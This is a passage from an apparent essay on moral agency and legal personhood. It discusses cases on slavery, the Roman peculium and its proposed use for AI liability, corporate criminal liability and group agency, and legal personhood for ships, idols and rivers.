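Adding moral emotion to the theory makes its separate sentience condition redundant, because guilt and compassion, as Véliz understands them, are feelings, and any being capable of them is already sentient. Sentience would then be required only because moral emotions have to be felt. Someone who thought that an unfeeling being could care about others in whatever way agency requires would have no other reason to accept the requirement.

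It is also unclear which emotions moral agency requires. Kant imagined a man who had lost all sympathy for others because of his own sorrows, but still helped them because he thought it was his duty. This man is surely a moral agent, and Kant admired him. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that some autistic people are similar, since they find it hard to read other people's feelings but are often very conscientious. Later research has weakened her example, though not Kant's, by showing that many autistic people feel plenty of concern once they notice that someone is upset.

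A defender can answer that Kant's man still cares about doing right, and count this caring as a moral emotion. This makes the condition much more plausible, but the condition then comes close to requiring that a moral agent be able to act for moral reasons, which is true by definition. Defenders who expanded sapience to exclude chimpanzees had the same problem.

A defender of the view must also say how much emotion moral agency requires. Psychopathic traits seem to vary continuously, and a cutoff of 30 on a checklist is a convenience for researchers. The requirement would have to concern what someone can feel, not what he does feel. Otherwise, a manager could become blameless by training himself not to think about the workers he was cheating. Even so, under the theory, a callous man with a faint conscience would be blameworthy, while a slightly worse man with no conscience would not. A defender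 can accept this perverse-sounding result because the law already treats a man who barely understands what he is doing differently from one who does not understand it at all.

Once the third condition is added, the rats and the psychopaths fail for opposite reasons. A rat that freed its cagemate out of compassion would have a moral emotion but could not examine it. The imaginary psychopath could examine any of his motives, but compassion would never be among them.

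## Enslaved people, punished as persons and owned as property

In 1859 a federal court in Virginia tried Amy, an enslaved woman, for stealing a letter. The lawyers on both sides accepted that she was a human being who could think, feel and make choices, but they disagreed about whether she was a "person". Her mental capacities were not in dispute, whereas researchers still disagree about what psychopaths can understand and feel. In the lawsuits about chimpanzees, people could also argue about the animals' minds, so Amy's case is a cleaner test of the legal claim that the law does or should recognise persons by their sapience and sentience.

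### The stolen letter

Amy belonged to Samuel Hairston of Patrick County. According to the report of *United States v. Amy* (Circuit Court, D. Virginia), she stole a letter containing money from the post office at Union Furnace. A federal act of 1825 set a prison term of two to ten years for "any person" who stole such a letter. Her lawyer, John Howard, suggested at the trial that a slave was not a person under the act. The trial judge put the question off until Roger Taney, the Chief Justice of the United States, could sit with him. Meanwhile, the jury convicted Amy, and Howard asked for a new trial.

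The report lists Howard as counsel for Amy's owner, Hairston. Howard did not deny that she had taken the letter, and he said she ought to be "whipped, and sent about her business" under state law. He objected to a prison term in Washington, which could deprive Hairston of ten years of her work.

Howard distinguished natural persons from legal persons. A slave was plainly a natural person, with "intellect, feeling, volition", which he said made a slave so valuable. But slaves had no legal rights, and he thought that nobody without rights could have legal responsibilities. Prison takes away liberty and a fine takes away property, and a slave had neither to lose. The Constitution also promised a jury of one's equals, so a slave would need a jury of twelve slaves, which Howard expected the judges to find absurd. He also argued that locking Amy up would take Hairston's property for public use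 without paying him.

The prosecutor, John Gregory, replied that the plainest way he could prove she was a person was to ask the judges to look at her.

Taney upheld the conviction. He pointed out that the Constitution used the word "person" for slaves in its clauses on the slave trade, on runaways and on representation in Congress. He reasoned that the word should have the same meaning in an act of Congress unless the act's purpose suggested otherwise. The purpose of this act suggested that it covered slaves, because if it did not, a thief could train a slave to rob the mail, and the slave could not testify against him. Taney wrote that a slave had a "twofold character": her owner had rights in her as property, but she was also a person who had to obey the law and whom the government could punish if she didn't. He considered Hairston's loss incidental, since the government was punishing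 a criminal and not putting Hairston's property to use.

Two years earlier, in the Dred Scott case, Taney had held that Black Americans descended from slaves could not be citizens and so could not sue as citizens in the federal courts. The Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Roger Brooke Taney, United States v. Amy (1859)* describes the two rulings as consistent because both imposed obligations on enslaved people and gave the rights to slaveholders.

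Howard argued that a slave has no rights and so cannot bear legal duties. This reverses Justice Peters's reasoning in Tommy's case that a chimpanzee cannot bear duties and so has no rights. Both assumed that a being has either both rights and duties or neither, but Taney gave Amy duties and no rights, just as the law gives a newborn rights and no duties.

### Lydia, and the three-fifths clause

Taney was not the first to call slaves both persons and property. The proposed Constitution of 1787 counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when it allotted seats in Congress, although slaves could not vote. Critics asked why slaves should count at all if the southern states treated them as property. Madison, in *The Federalist 54*, a newspaper essay of February 1788, answered in the voice of an imaginary southerner. (Some have attributed the essay to Alexander Hamilton, but the internal evidence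 favours Madison.)

The southerner says that a slave is property because a master can sell him, confine him, beat him and make him work for someone else's benefit. But he says the law also regards the slave as "a moral person", since it protects his life and limbs from violence, even his master's, and punishes him for violence against others. The southerner concedes that the laws have taken rights away from slaves, and that if the laws restored those rights, nobody could refuse slaves an equal share of representation. He does not claim that slaves lack any ability that free people have. Madison called some of this reasoning "a little strained" but accepted the clause.

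The law protected life and limb less than the southerner said, at least in North Carolina. *State v. Mann*, decided by the Supreme Court of North Carolina in 1829, concerned Lydia, an enslaved woman whom John Mann had hired from her owner for a year. Mann began to punish her for a small offence, she ran, and when she would not stop he shot her. Murray describes the wound as grave in a short history of the case. The trial judge told the jurors to convict Mann of battery if they thought the punishment cruel and out of proportion, and they convicted him.

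The state's highest court reversed the conviction. Judge Thomas Ruffin held that someone who hires a slave temporarily has the owner's authority, and that an owner commits no crime by beating his slave unless a statute forbids it. The lawyers had compared masters with parents and teachers, who may use only moderate force. Ruffin rejected the comparison because a parent's power exists for the child's good, while a master's exists for the master's profit. He thought no argument could persuade a slave that he had a natural duty to work for someone else, since even the most stupid must "feel and know" that this was false. He concluded that only force would make slaves obey, so the master's power "must be absolute". Ruffin admitted that everyone must reject this principle on moral grounds. NCpedia's *State v. John Mann* reports that the novelist Harriet Beecher Stowe, a famous opponent of slavery,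 respected his candour.

In *Mann*, Ruffin denied enslaved people protection partly because they could think. His reasoning depends on Lydia's sapience, because a creature that could not weigh reasons would not see through a bad justification for its own captivity, and its owner would not need absolute power to overcome its judgement.

He also left in place an earlier ruling that a stranger who beat a slave could be guilty of a crime. If a stranger had fired the same shot, the state could have prosecuted him. Lydia's mind and pain would have been the same, so her legal protection depended on who shot her.

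### What the cases do to the legal claim

The cases of Amy and Lydia refute the descriptive half of the legal claim, at least as a claim about rights. Both were sapient and sentient, but the law let other people own them. Conversely, the infants with anencephaly had neither capacity, yet the law still protected them as persons.

A defender could answer that Taney did recognise Amy as a person. He was right to do so under the Orthodox View, which holds that anything that bears a legal duty is a legal person. But the only result for her was a prison sentence. The legal claim is hardly worth defending if it says only that beings with both capacities will have some legal position or other.

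Kurki's Bundle Theory describes her situation better. She had criminal responsibility, which is an active incident of personhood and a heavy burden, but she lacked the most important passive incident, immunity from being owned. She also lacked the active incidents that benefit their holder. Taney said that a slave could own nothing and make no contract, so he doubted that a court could lawfully jail a slave for failing to pay a fine.

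Taney's one remark bearing on sentience was that slaves feared imprisonment as much as free people and "felt" it "as severely". He was answering Howard's argument that prison meant nothing to someone without liberty. The insanity tests do not refer to feeling, but Taney did when he explained why a punishment fitted. His remark supports the idea that a being must be able to suffer for prison to punish it, but does not show that it must be able to suffer to be guilty.

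### Douglass on what the slaveholders conceded

Frederick Douglass, a leading abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, gave the speech *What to the Slave Is the 4th of July?* to an anti-slavery society in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852. He refused to argue that a slave was a man, because the slaveholders had already admitted it in their statutes. He said that a Black man in Virginia could be put to death for any of seventy-two crimes, however ignorant he was, while only two of them carried that penalty for a white man. Douglass took this as an admission that the slave was a "moral, intellectual and responsible being".

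The argument assumes that a state that threatens people with punishment for breaking its laws believes they can understand and obey those laws. Howard replied seven years later that states also order the killing of dangerous animals without conceding that the animals are responsible. The hanging of the sow at Savigny supports him, since the court there punished an animal without asking what it understood.

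So punishment by itself is weaker evidence than Douglass claimed, but he also pointed to Southern laws that made it a crime to teach slaves to read and write. He offered to debate the slave's humanity once someone could show him a similar law about cattle. These laws are much harder to explain away, because a ban on teaching people to read has little point unless they can learn and legislators fear what they will do with what they read. Howard denied that slaves had any civil obligations, but he conceded a good deal when he said that masters punished them according to "principles of natural justice and moral obligation", since he could not have said this about punishing a dangerous dog.

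This kind of argument shows that slaveholders were inconsistent, but the laws alone could not prove that enslaved people were moral agents, because people can concede something false. Douglass's direct evidence was that Black Americans built ships, kept accounts, wrote books, raised families and practised law and medicine. The prosecutor in Virginia appealed to the same kind of evidence when he told the judges to look at Amy.

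Punishments did not match people's capacity either. In *Atkins*, the US Supreme Court reasoned that people who understand less deserve less punishment. Yet Virginia kept enslaved people from learning and then punished them far more harshly than people who had been to school.

### Judging the law by the theory

Douglass's argument supports the other half of the legal claim, the proposal about what the law should be. Enslaved people had the same capacities as their owners. Anyone who thinks rights should follow sapience and sentience can therefore say exactly what was wrong with Virginia's laws. They recognised these capacities as grounds for punishing enslaved people but not as grounds for protecting them. That criticism needs a standard outside the statute book. A legalist, for whom a legal person is whatever the law makes one, can still call slavery wicked, but must find the standard somewhere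 other than in the concept of a legal person.

The same cases show why we shouldn't infer a person's capacities from the law. A historian might conclude from Virginia's property law alone that Amy had no more of a mind than a horse, or from its criminal law alone that she was more responsible than a white man. Both conclusions would be wrong, because legislators wrote these laws to protect slaveholders' investment and control the enslaved population.

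The theory deserves only limited credit for condemning slavery, since the suffering alone would be reason enough to see that slavery was wrong. A standard that includes sapience also gives a slaveholder something to dispute. Howard spoke of differences in the "natural constitution" of the races and claimed that slaves had an inborn talent for theft. A judge who believed him could have applied the theory and reached a racist result. And if the standard measured only what someone could already do, the bans on teaching enslaved people to read would have made slavery look more justified, so a sensible version would have to count the ability to learn.

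### The Roman peculium

Virginia's slaves could not make contracts, but slaves in ancient Rome, whose minds were no different, ran shops, banks and estates. Roman law had to find ways to allow this, because a slave could not own property, sue or be sued. Pelloso (2018), in *Serviles personae in Roman Law*, observes that the rules on sale and agency treated slaves sometimes as mere objects and sometimes as real individuals.

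At first, a master could benefit from his slave's contracts without being bound by them. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that this made outsiders reluctant to deal with slaves. As slave-run businesses multiplied after the second century BC, the praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, gradually introduced six remedies against the master. Three of them made him liable without limit. For example, a master who appointed his slave to run a shop or a ship was liable for whatever the slave did within that job.

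The other three relied on the *peculium*, a fund that a master let his slave manage. The fund legally belonged to the master, though slaves often used it to buy their freedom. A creditor could sue the master up to the value of the fund, even over a deal the master had forbidden. Two adjustments applied. The master first deducted anything the slave owed him, and if he had himself gained from the deal, the creditor could claim that gain as well:

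most the creditor could recover = peculium − slave's debts to the master + master's gain

Suppose the fund is worth 1,000 coins, and the slave owes his master 400 and an oil merchant 900. The master is paid first, so the merchant gets 600. If oil worth 200 went to the master's own kitchen, the merchant gets 800. Under the remaining remedy, a master who knew that his slave was trading with the fund lost his priority and had to share with the other creditors in proportion to their claims. Ignoring the oil used in the kitchen, the merchant would then get about 692 and the master about 308.

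Some lawyers would like to copy this for machines. Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* discusses the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo's idea of a digital peculium, a fund that would pay claims arising from a robot's dealings without making the robot an electronic person. The technology lawyer Andrew Katz described an earlier and more detailed scheme in SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), with a public register of trading programs. Anyone about to deal with a program could look up its owner, the size of its fund and the outstanding claims against it. A bank or insurer would back the fund. The owner of a registered program would risk only the fund, except in cases such as fraud, while the owner of an unregistered one would be liable for everything it did.

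Katz was puzzled by how a Roman merchant could know what a slave's fund contained or stop the master from emptying it. The register solves that problem. But a slave who hoped to buy his freedom had a reason to trade well, and Katz admits that it is difficult to see how to give a program a similar incentive.

Heine and Quintavalla would borrow the other remedies too. For example, if several pricing programs learned to fix prices together and nobody could tell which had started it, the owners who profited would pay into a common pool for the victims. None of these schemes requires a machine to understand a promise or deserve blame, so adopting one would not be evidence that machines are moral agents.

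### Objections to the comparison

Using slavery as a model for anything invites objection. The peculium made owning people safer and more profitable, and admiring it as a neat piece of commercial law means forgetting the man who did the work. Comparing enslaved people with software also risks repeating the slaveholders' pretence that a person can be a tool.

Cursi (2026), in *IA*, an Italian essay on AI and liability, makes a different objection as a historian of Roman law. She argues that a slave was a person whom the jurists placed under the rules for things, whereas a machine is a thing. When a slave injured someone, the master had to pay or hand over the slave only if the slave had acted with malice or fault, and a machine has no malice to examine. The slave's state of mind also affected the master's liability for business deals. Cursi adds that the slave escaped direct liability because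 he was under his master's power, not because he was property, since a free son under his father's power was in much the same position. She thinks the comparison should focus on the person who answers for the slave, but that even then the Roman household is a misleading guide to modern liability.

Heine and Quintavalla already accept much of this. They write that slaves were thinking and sentient persons, that AI systems are not, and that Roman law offers neither a model nor an argument for making robots legal persons. They want to take from it only the structure of a problem in which an owner profits from decisions he can't fully predict or supervise, and outsiders need to know who will pay when those decisions go wrong.

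This reply is fairly convincing about contracts, because a register and a fund can work without anyone asking what the program intended. It is less convincing about injuries, where liability in Roman law depended on whether the slave was at fault. It also doesn't explain why the model has to be slavery. Katz himself compares the peculium to the limited company, which caps an owner's losses without any slaves. The best answer is that the Roman rules were written for agents who made their own decisions, and are varied enough that they may suggest solutions that company law does not.

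The reply also depends on machines having no feelings or interests of their own. If a machine had either, a digital peculium would let the machine's owner profit from the work of someone who could own nothing, as the Roman peculium did for slaveholders.

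## Corporations, ships, idols and rivers as legal persons

A limited company can do most of what Roman law kept a slave from doing. It can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Courts can also convict it of crimes, including manslaughter. Yet the company itself feels nothing, though the people connected with it can suffer. Criminal responsibility is the active incident of legal personhood that bears most closely on moral agency, so a company is a harder case for the sentience requirement than an infant or an ape.

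### How a railway came to have intentions

For most of 1904 the New York Central railway's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds. Its traffic managers agreed to charge one Detroit dealer only 18 cents, because he might otherwise ship his sugar by water. The railway collected the full rate and later refunded the difference. The Elkins Act of 1903 banned such rebates, and treated anything an employee did within the scope of his job as the railway's own act. A jury convicted both the company and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy. The court fined him $6,000 and the railway $108,000.

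The railway's lawyers argued that the fine took money from innocent shareholders, and that no crime could be the company's because neither its directors nor its shareholders had the power to authorise one. The older English writers supported them, since William Blackstone had held that a corporation could not commit a crime.

In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the railroad's conviction for giving illegal rebates. Companies already had to pay damages for wrongs their agents committed at work, and Justice Day, writing for the Court, thought it "only a step farther" to impute the agents' acts, knowledge and purposes to the company in criminal law. His main reason was the practical one that laws against rebates had failed while only individuals faced punishment, because the companies kept the benefit.

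Day also quoted a textbook's argument that if the "invisible, intangible essence of air" called a corporation can level mountains and run trains, it can intend to do so. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because labourers levelled the mountains. If a company acts only in the sense that people act for it, any intention it has is also one that people form for it.

Lawyers call the rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) explain in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that prosecutors must prove that at least one employee committed every element of the offence, including the guilty state of mind, while doing his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The court attributes a human being's guilt to the company, so the conviction is not evidence that something without feelings can be a moral agent. Hasnas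 (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls the 1909 decision a serious mistake. He thinks vicarious guilt contradicts the values of Anglo-American criminal law and would abandon corporate criminal liability.

### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes no single employee is guilty. James McDonough was a regular customer at a branch of the Bank of New England. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, he gave a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount within fifteen days. The bank reported none of his until May 1985, after it received a subpoena.

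The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. If one employee knew part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. Lawyers call this the collective-knowledge doctrine. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, but McDonough and two former head tellers tried with it were acquitted.

The First Circuit approved the jury instruction in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The judges reasoned that large companies divide up their work, so a company should not be able to claim innocence because no single employee knew all the relevant facts.

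But the crime also required the bank to break the rule wilfully, and knowledge alone was not enough for that. The trial judge told the jurors they could find wilfulness if some employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. A witness said that a head teller had once deliberately not reported McDonough because he was "a good customer". The appeals judges also mentioned that employees had suspected McDonough of being a bookmaker, and held that failing even to ask whether his withdrawals were reportable could amount to flagrant indifference. Nyquist and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, infer that the conviction rested on the teller and so on ordinary *respondeat superior*, but this inference leaves out what the judges said about indifference.

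Courts have since been reluctant to go further. In 2004 Julia McCauley, who had brain damage and dementia, left a Massachusetts nursing home in her wheelchair, fell down the front steps and died. A doctor had ordered that she wear a bracelet that would lock the doors when she approached. An administrative employee misunderstood an instruction to tidy the treatment sheets and deleted the order. A nursing supervisor later checked McCauley's sheet twice without restoring it, and on the last night a substitute nurse who did not know her found nothing on the sheet about a bracelet.

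Prosecutors wanted to combine these failures to convict the home's operating company of involuntary manslaughter, which requires recklessness. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts ruled this out. It held that a company has a guilty state of mind only if at least one employee who acts or fails to act has it, so carelessness by several employees cannot be added together to make recklessness. The court distinguished the bank's case because the offence there required little more than knowledge.

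The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, reasoned similarly in a civil case about false claims for government money. A contractor had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material while working for firms with an interest in that recycling. The trial judge had let jurors pool the knowledge of all the company's employees, and it was held liable for about $6.5 million. The appeals judges objected that this let jurors find the company liable for knowingly making false claims even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflict, and even if the company had made reasonable efforts to find conflicts. They threw out the verdict on the false claims but added that a company whose structure keeps it from learning the truth might be acting in deliberate ignorance.

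According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, most federal appeals courts accept collective knowledge. The Massachusetts judges wrote that most federal courts that have considered the matter require at least one employee to have the guilty state of mind. Both statements can be true if courts let employees' knowledge be combined to show what a company knew, but not to show wrongful intent. The US Justice Department has also become more cautious. In December 2025, two of its senior officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge a person.

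If the law requires a guilty individual, a company can escape conviction for serious wrongdoing, as happened after the British ferry disaster that Diamantis (2016) describes in *Corporate Criminal Minds*. The ship sailed with her bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. The company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the court acquitted it of manslaughter because no individual had been grossly negligent. Parliament later passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under that Act, a court asks whether the way a company organised its activities, with senior management playing a substantial part, was a gross breach of its duty of care, and it can convict the company even if no manager is guilty of an offence.

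For other crimes, British law still requires a guilty individual, but a wider range of people now counts. It used to attribute to a company only the crimes of its "directing mind and will", usually someone at the very top. Parliament first loosened this rule for economic crimes such as fraud, according to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Reed Smith explains that since 29 June 2026, a company has been guilty of any offence that one of its senior managers commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority.

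The 2007 Act is better evidence about moral agency than *New York Central*, because liability under the Act depends on how the company itself ran its business. But Parliament may only have wanted to make ferries safer, and the company can really be to blame only if it is an agent.

### Three directors and a leaking valve

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. A well-run company may have shared beliefs and goals to act on, unlike a crowd at a bus stop. List and Pettit think that a company's beliefs can differ from those of the people who run it.

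Suppose a chemical company has three directors, Irene, Jonas and Karim. They agree that the company should close a plant if and only if a valve is leaking and such a leak would be dangerous. They vote as follows.

| | Is the valve leaking? | Would a leak be dangerous? | Should the plant close? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irene | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jonas | Yes | No | No |
| Karim | No | Yes | No |
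| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent, even though each director's own views are consistent. A board that adopted all three would hold that the valve is leaking, the leak is dangerous, and the plant should stay open, despite having agreed that a dangerous leak is reason enough to close it.

A cleverer way of counting votes will not help. Suppose the board wants a rule that always gives it a complete and consistent set of views, counts each director equally, and treats every proposition in the same way. Whether the board accepts a proposition can then depend only on how many directors accept it. Now consider these three propositions:

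- The valve is leaking. (Irene and Jonas accept this.)
- A leak would be dangerous. (Irene and Karim accept this.)
- It is not the case that the valve is leaking and a leak would be dangerous. (Jonas and Karim accept this.)

Each of the three claims has two supporters, so under the rule the board must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all would be contradictory. So would rejecting them all, because the board would then have to accept that the valve is not leaking, that a leak would not be dangerous, and that the valve is leaking and a leak would be dangerous. Therefore, no such rule exists. List and Pettit proved a general result of this kind in 2002, for groups of any size above one.

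The board therefore has to give something up. If it votes only on whether to close the plant, the plant will stay open, but the board can't defend that decision by citing its views about the valve. It could instead vote only on the first two questions and work out the third from the answers, but it would then close the plant even though two of the three directors think it should stay open.

With a third condition, that the company can afford to close the plant, the company can even act against the unanimous view of its directors. If each of the three directors rejects a different condition, they all think the plant should stay open, but each condition passes by two votes to one and the company closes the plant.

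List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend on its members but are not simply theirs. Pettit had argued in 2007 that a group can be responsible for what it does. To be responsible, it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. The chemical company seems to meet these conditions, since its directors can put the danger to the neighbours on the agenda and act on what they decide.

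The voting example does not prove all this. A family that lets a coin decide its holidays may end up somewhere nobody wanted to go, but that does not make the family an agent. Agency depends on whether the group notices when its commitments conflict, corrects them and acts on the correction. Some companies do this with minutes, audits and lawyers. When a company contradicts itself for years, it is less clear that there is one agent to blame.

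### Is a company's agency borrowed?

List has also argued, tentatively, that group agents are not conscious. If he is right, and he and Pettit are right that some groups are moral agents, then some moral agents feel nothing and the sentience requirement is false.

Defenders can reply that a company's agency is borrowed. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes that companies contain consciousness in the form of their members, and that someone might therefore say consciousness is still needed to give rise to the group's agency. Irene worries about the neighbours and Karim imagines the fumes. Without people like them, there would be no votes to count. The requirement could then become:

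*Nothing is a moral agent unless it can feel or has members who can.*

This repair covers every ordinary company, but not one run entirely by software. How well it works depends on the reason for the requirement. Véliz's reason was that an agent must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. A company's members can supply that understanding, since a director who once burned her hand knows what a burn feels like and can vote accordingly. But if the reason is that an agent must itself care how things turn out, the company does not meet the requirement, even if its directors do care.

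Calling a company's agency "borrowed" also proves less than it seems to. A person's agency depends on brain cells that are not agents, and nobody says that she borrows it from them. A defender can reply that directors, unlike brain cells, could each resign, object or call the police. So when a company does wrong, someone could usually have stopped it, and blaming the company may be shorthand for blaming several people at once.

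Pettit answers that the shorthand sometimes leaves out part of the blame. In the ferry disaster, each person's fault may have been too small for a conviction, although together the faults produced something dreadful. Pettit would assign the rest of the blame to the company. But there may be no blame left over, because many small faults may sometimes cause a disaster for which nobody deserves great blame. Johnson (2021) would extend moral agency to collective bodies that have power, freedom and the capacity to act on moral demands, partly because only such bodies can deal with pandemics and climate change. That is a good reason to want them to have duties, but it does not show that they can be blamed.

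So the reply preserves the idea that moral agency always depends on feeling somewhere, but not the original requirement that the agent itself be able to feel. To keep that requirement, a defender has to deny that companies are moral agents and treat talk of a guilty company as shorthand or a legal convenience. That position is reasonable, but List and Pettit have made it harder to assume without argument.

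### Punishing a body that cannot suffer

Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, supposedly said that a corporation has no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked. The Californian utility PG&E is an example of this difficulty.

In 2010 one of PG&E's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people. Prosecutors had told the grand jury that it could consider all the employees' actions together. But at the trial, according to Nyquist and colleagues, the judge told jurors that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. The jurors convicted PG&E of several crimes. The sentence included a $3 million fine, five years' probation, community service and an order to advertise its convictions.

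PG&E was on probation in 2018 when its equipment started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The judge said a human being could have faced 90 years in prison. He fined the company about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed and less than two hours' revenue. Civil claims cost it far more, including a trust for fire victims nominally worth $13.5 billion.

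A large enough fine can deter, and a fine can take away the profits of a crime, but it hurts only people such as shareholders, employees and customers, not the company itself. The railway made this complaint in 1909. Part of the answer is that punishing a guilty person usually hurts innocent people too. When a father goes to prison, his children lose his wages and their time with him, but the court has not convicted them. Shareholders also chose to own part of the business and would have kept the gains if no one had found out.

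Dissolving a corporation is the nearest thing to a death sentence, and it can have worse side effects. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees worldwide before the scandal over its client Enron. In March 2002 prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing an investigation into Enron, and many of its staff and foreign practices left before a jury convicted it that June. It then gave up its right to audit public companies, and what remained of it collapsed. In 2005, when hardly any of the firm was left, the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly.

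Whether any of this is punishment depends on how punishment is defined. If punishment must make the offender suffer, nobody can punish a company. But the philosopher Joel Feinberg defines punishment as harsh treatment that expresses society's condemnation. A court could punish a company in this sense, by taking away money and freedom of action that the company needs for its goals and condemning it publicly. Taney's remark that slaves felt imprisonment as severely as free people better fits the view that punishment requires suffering.

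Even if the first view is right, a company could still be guilty, just as a murderer who dies before sentencing is still guilty though he can't be punished. A better test of a company's moral agency is how it responds to criticism. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in 2017 that companies can have states that function like guilt, as when a company admits a wrong, compensates the victims and changes how it makes decisions. A company that did this because its directors saw that it had treated people badly would be responding to a moral reason, while one that did it only to avoid the next fine would be more like the imaginary psychopath.

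### Ships in the dock

Ships have no directors, no votes and no procedures for reaching a decision, yet lawyers have long sued them by name. If a ship damages a harbour or fails to pay for repairs, an American claimant can bring an action *in rem*, against the thing itself:

1. The claimant sues the ship in the district where she is lying.
2. A marshal arrests her, so that she cannot sail.
3. The owner can appear and post security for the claim, in which case the ship may leave.
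4. If nobody appears and the claim succeeds, the court sells the ship and pays the claimant from the proceeds.

Judges have sometimes spoken as if a ship were to blame. In 1840 the captain of the American brig *Malek Adhel* attacked several vessels without his owners' knowledge. In 1844 the US Supreme Court let the government confiscate the brig, and Justice Story wrote that the law treated it "as the offender". The court returned the cargo because the owners were innocent. In *The China* (1868) the same court held a steamship liable for a collision caused by a pilot whom New York law required it to take. The owner would not have been liable under *respondeat superior*, because he had not chosen the pilot.

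In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the obvious explanation for suing the ship. The owner may live abroad and be out of reach, but the ship is in the harbour and worth money. English judges have since abandoned the fiction that the ship herself is the defendant. In 1997 the House of Lords held in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* that an action against a ship is really an action against her owners. As with the sow at Savigny, no one asked what the *Malek Adhel* had understood, though in the ship's case no one supposed she could understand anything.

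### The idol's wishes

A Hindu idol can also own property and go to court. In *Mullick v. Mullick* (1925), members of a Calcutta family took turns worshipping a family deity, and one of them claimed the right to move the idol to his own house during his turn. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court for British India, held that the idol was a "juristic entity" rather than mere property. It could sue and be sued, and a manager looked after its interests.

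Lord Shaw went further and said that the idol's own will about its location had to be respected. The family could not be trusted to state that will because they were quarrelling among themselves. He therefore wanted a disinterested person to represent the idol, and sent the case back for the court in Calcutta to draw up a scheme for the worship.

To a believer, the deity is a conscious being with real wishes, so the case may not be an exception to the theory. The judges relied on Hindu custom and earlier rulings, so they did not have to decide whether the deity was conscious and had wishes. Their decision protected the worship and the property dedicated to it against whichever relative had possession. India's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2019, in the dispute over the site in Ayodhya where a crowd had destroyed a mosque. It accepted that the deity Ram was a legal person and awarded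 him the land, but it refused to treat the land itself as a legal person.

### How people act for the Whanganui River

New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017 made the Whanganui River a legal person. It settled a grievance that Māori along the river had pursued since the nineteenth century. The Act describes the river, from the mountains to the sea, as an indivisible living whole with physical and metaphysical elements, and it recognises the saying "I am the River and the River is me".

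The river has all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person, and human guardians exercise them:

1. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one guardian and the government nominates another. Together they hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, and the Act calls them the human face of the river.
2. The guardians must speak for the river and promote its health and wellbeing, following four values set out in the Act. A small advisory group supports them.
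3. Suppose a factory wants permission to discharge waste upstream. Officials must take the river's status and the four values into account, and the guardians can object in the river's name.
4. If the dispute reaches a court, the guardians instruct the lawyers. They can also sign contracts for the river.
5. The guardians look after the parts of the riverbed that had belonged to the government, and a fund of NZ$30 million to support the river's health.

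The Act did not give the river ownership of its water, and it did not affect private property or existing permits, so a hydroelectric scheme could continue diverting water from the headwaters.

The chemical company's directors are part of the company, and its procedures turn their votes into its decisions. The Whanganui's guardians are not part of the river in that sense, at least on a secular view. They decide for it, as a guardian decides for a newborn. But a newborn can be hungry or in pain, and her guardian can be right or wrong about that. What counts as good for a river depends much more on what people value about it, such as clean water, eels or its dignity as an ancestor.

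### Rivers that lost their status, and newer grants

In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons, drawing on the law about idols, and put state officials in charge of protecting them. The state government appealed, asking who would have to pay if one of the rivers, which flow through several states, flooded and drowned somebody. India's Supreme Court stayed the ruling that July.

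Lake Erie lost its legal status for different reasons. In 2014 toxic algae left several hundred thousand people around Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for about three days. In February 2019 the city's voters approved a Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which gave the lake a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let any resident sue to enforce it. A farming business that feared lawsuits over its fertiliser challenged the measure the next day. A federal judge struck it down in 2020, ruling that it was too vague for anyone to know what it prohibited and that a city had no power to regulate a lake that large.

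Neither court examined whether a river or a lake has a mind. The objections concerned who pays, who sues and who has authority, matters that the New Zealand Act had specified in detail.

Other grants have lasted longer. Spain made the Mar Menor, a polluted saltwater lagoon, a legal person in 2022, and its Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024. In January 2025 New Zealand's parliament gave the same status to Taranaki Maunga, a volcano, as part of another settlement with Māori. In November 2025 the Colorado River Indian Tribes, whose reservation lies in Arizona and California, recognised the Colorado River as a person under tribal law.

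### Good reasons to recognise persons without minds

Each of these legal persons is a counterexample to the legal claim's description of existing law. The ship *Malek Adhel* could not think or feel, but American law treated it as an offender. The Whanganui River can own land and be a party to lawsuits.

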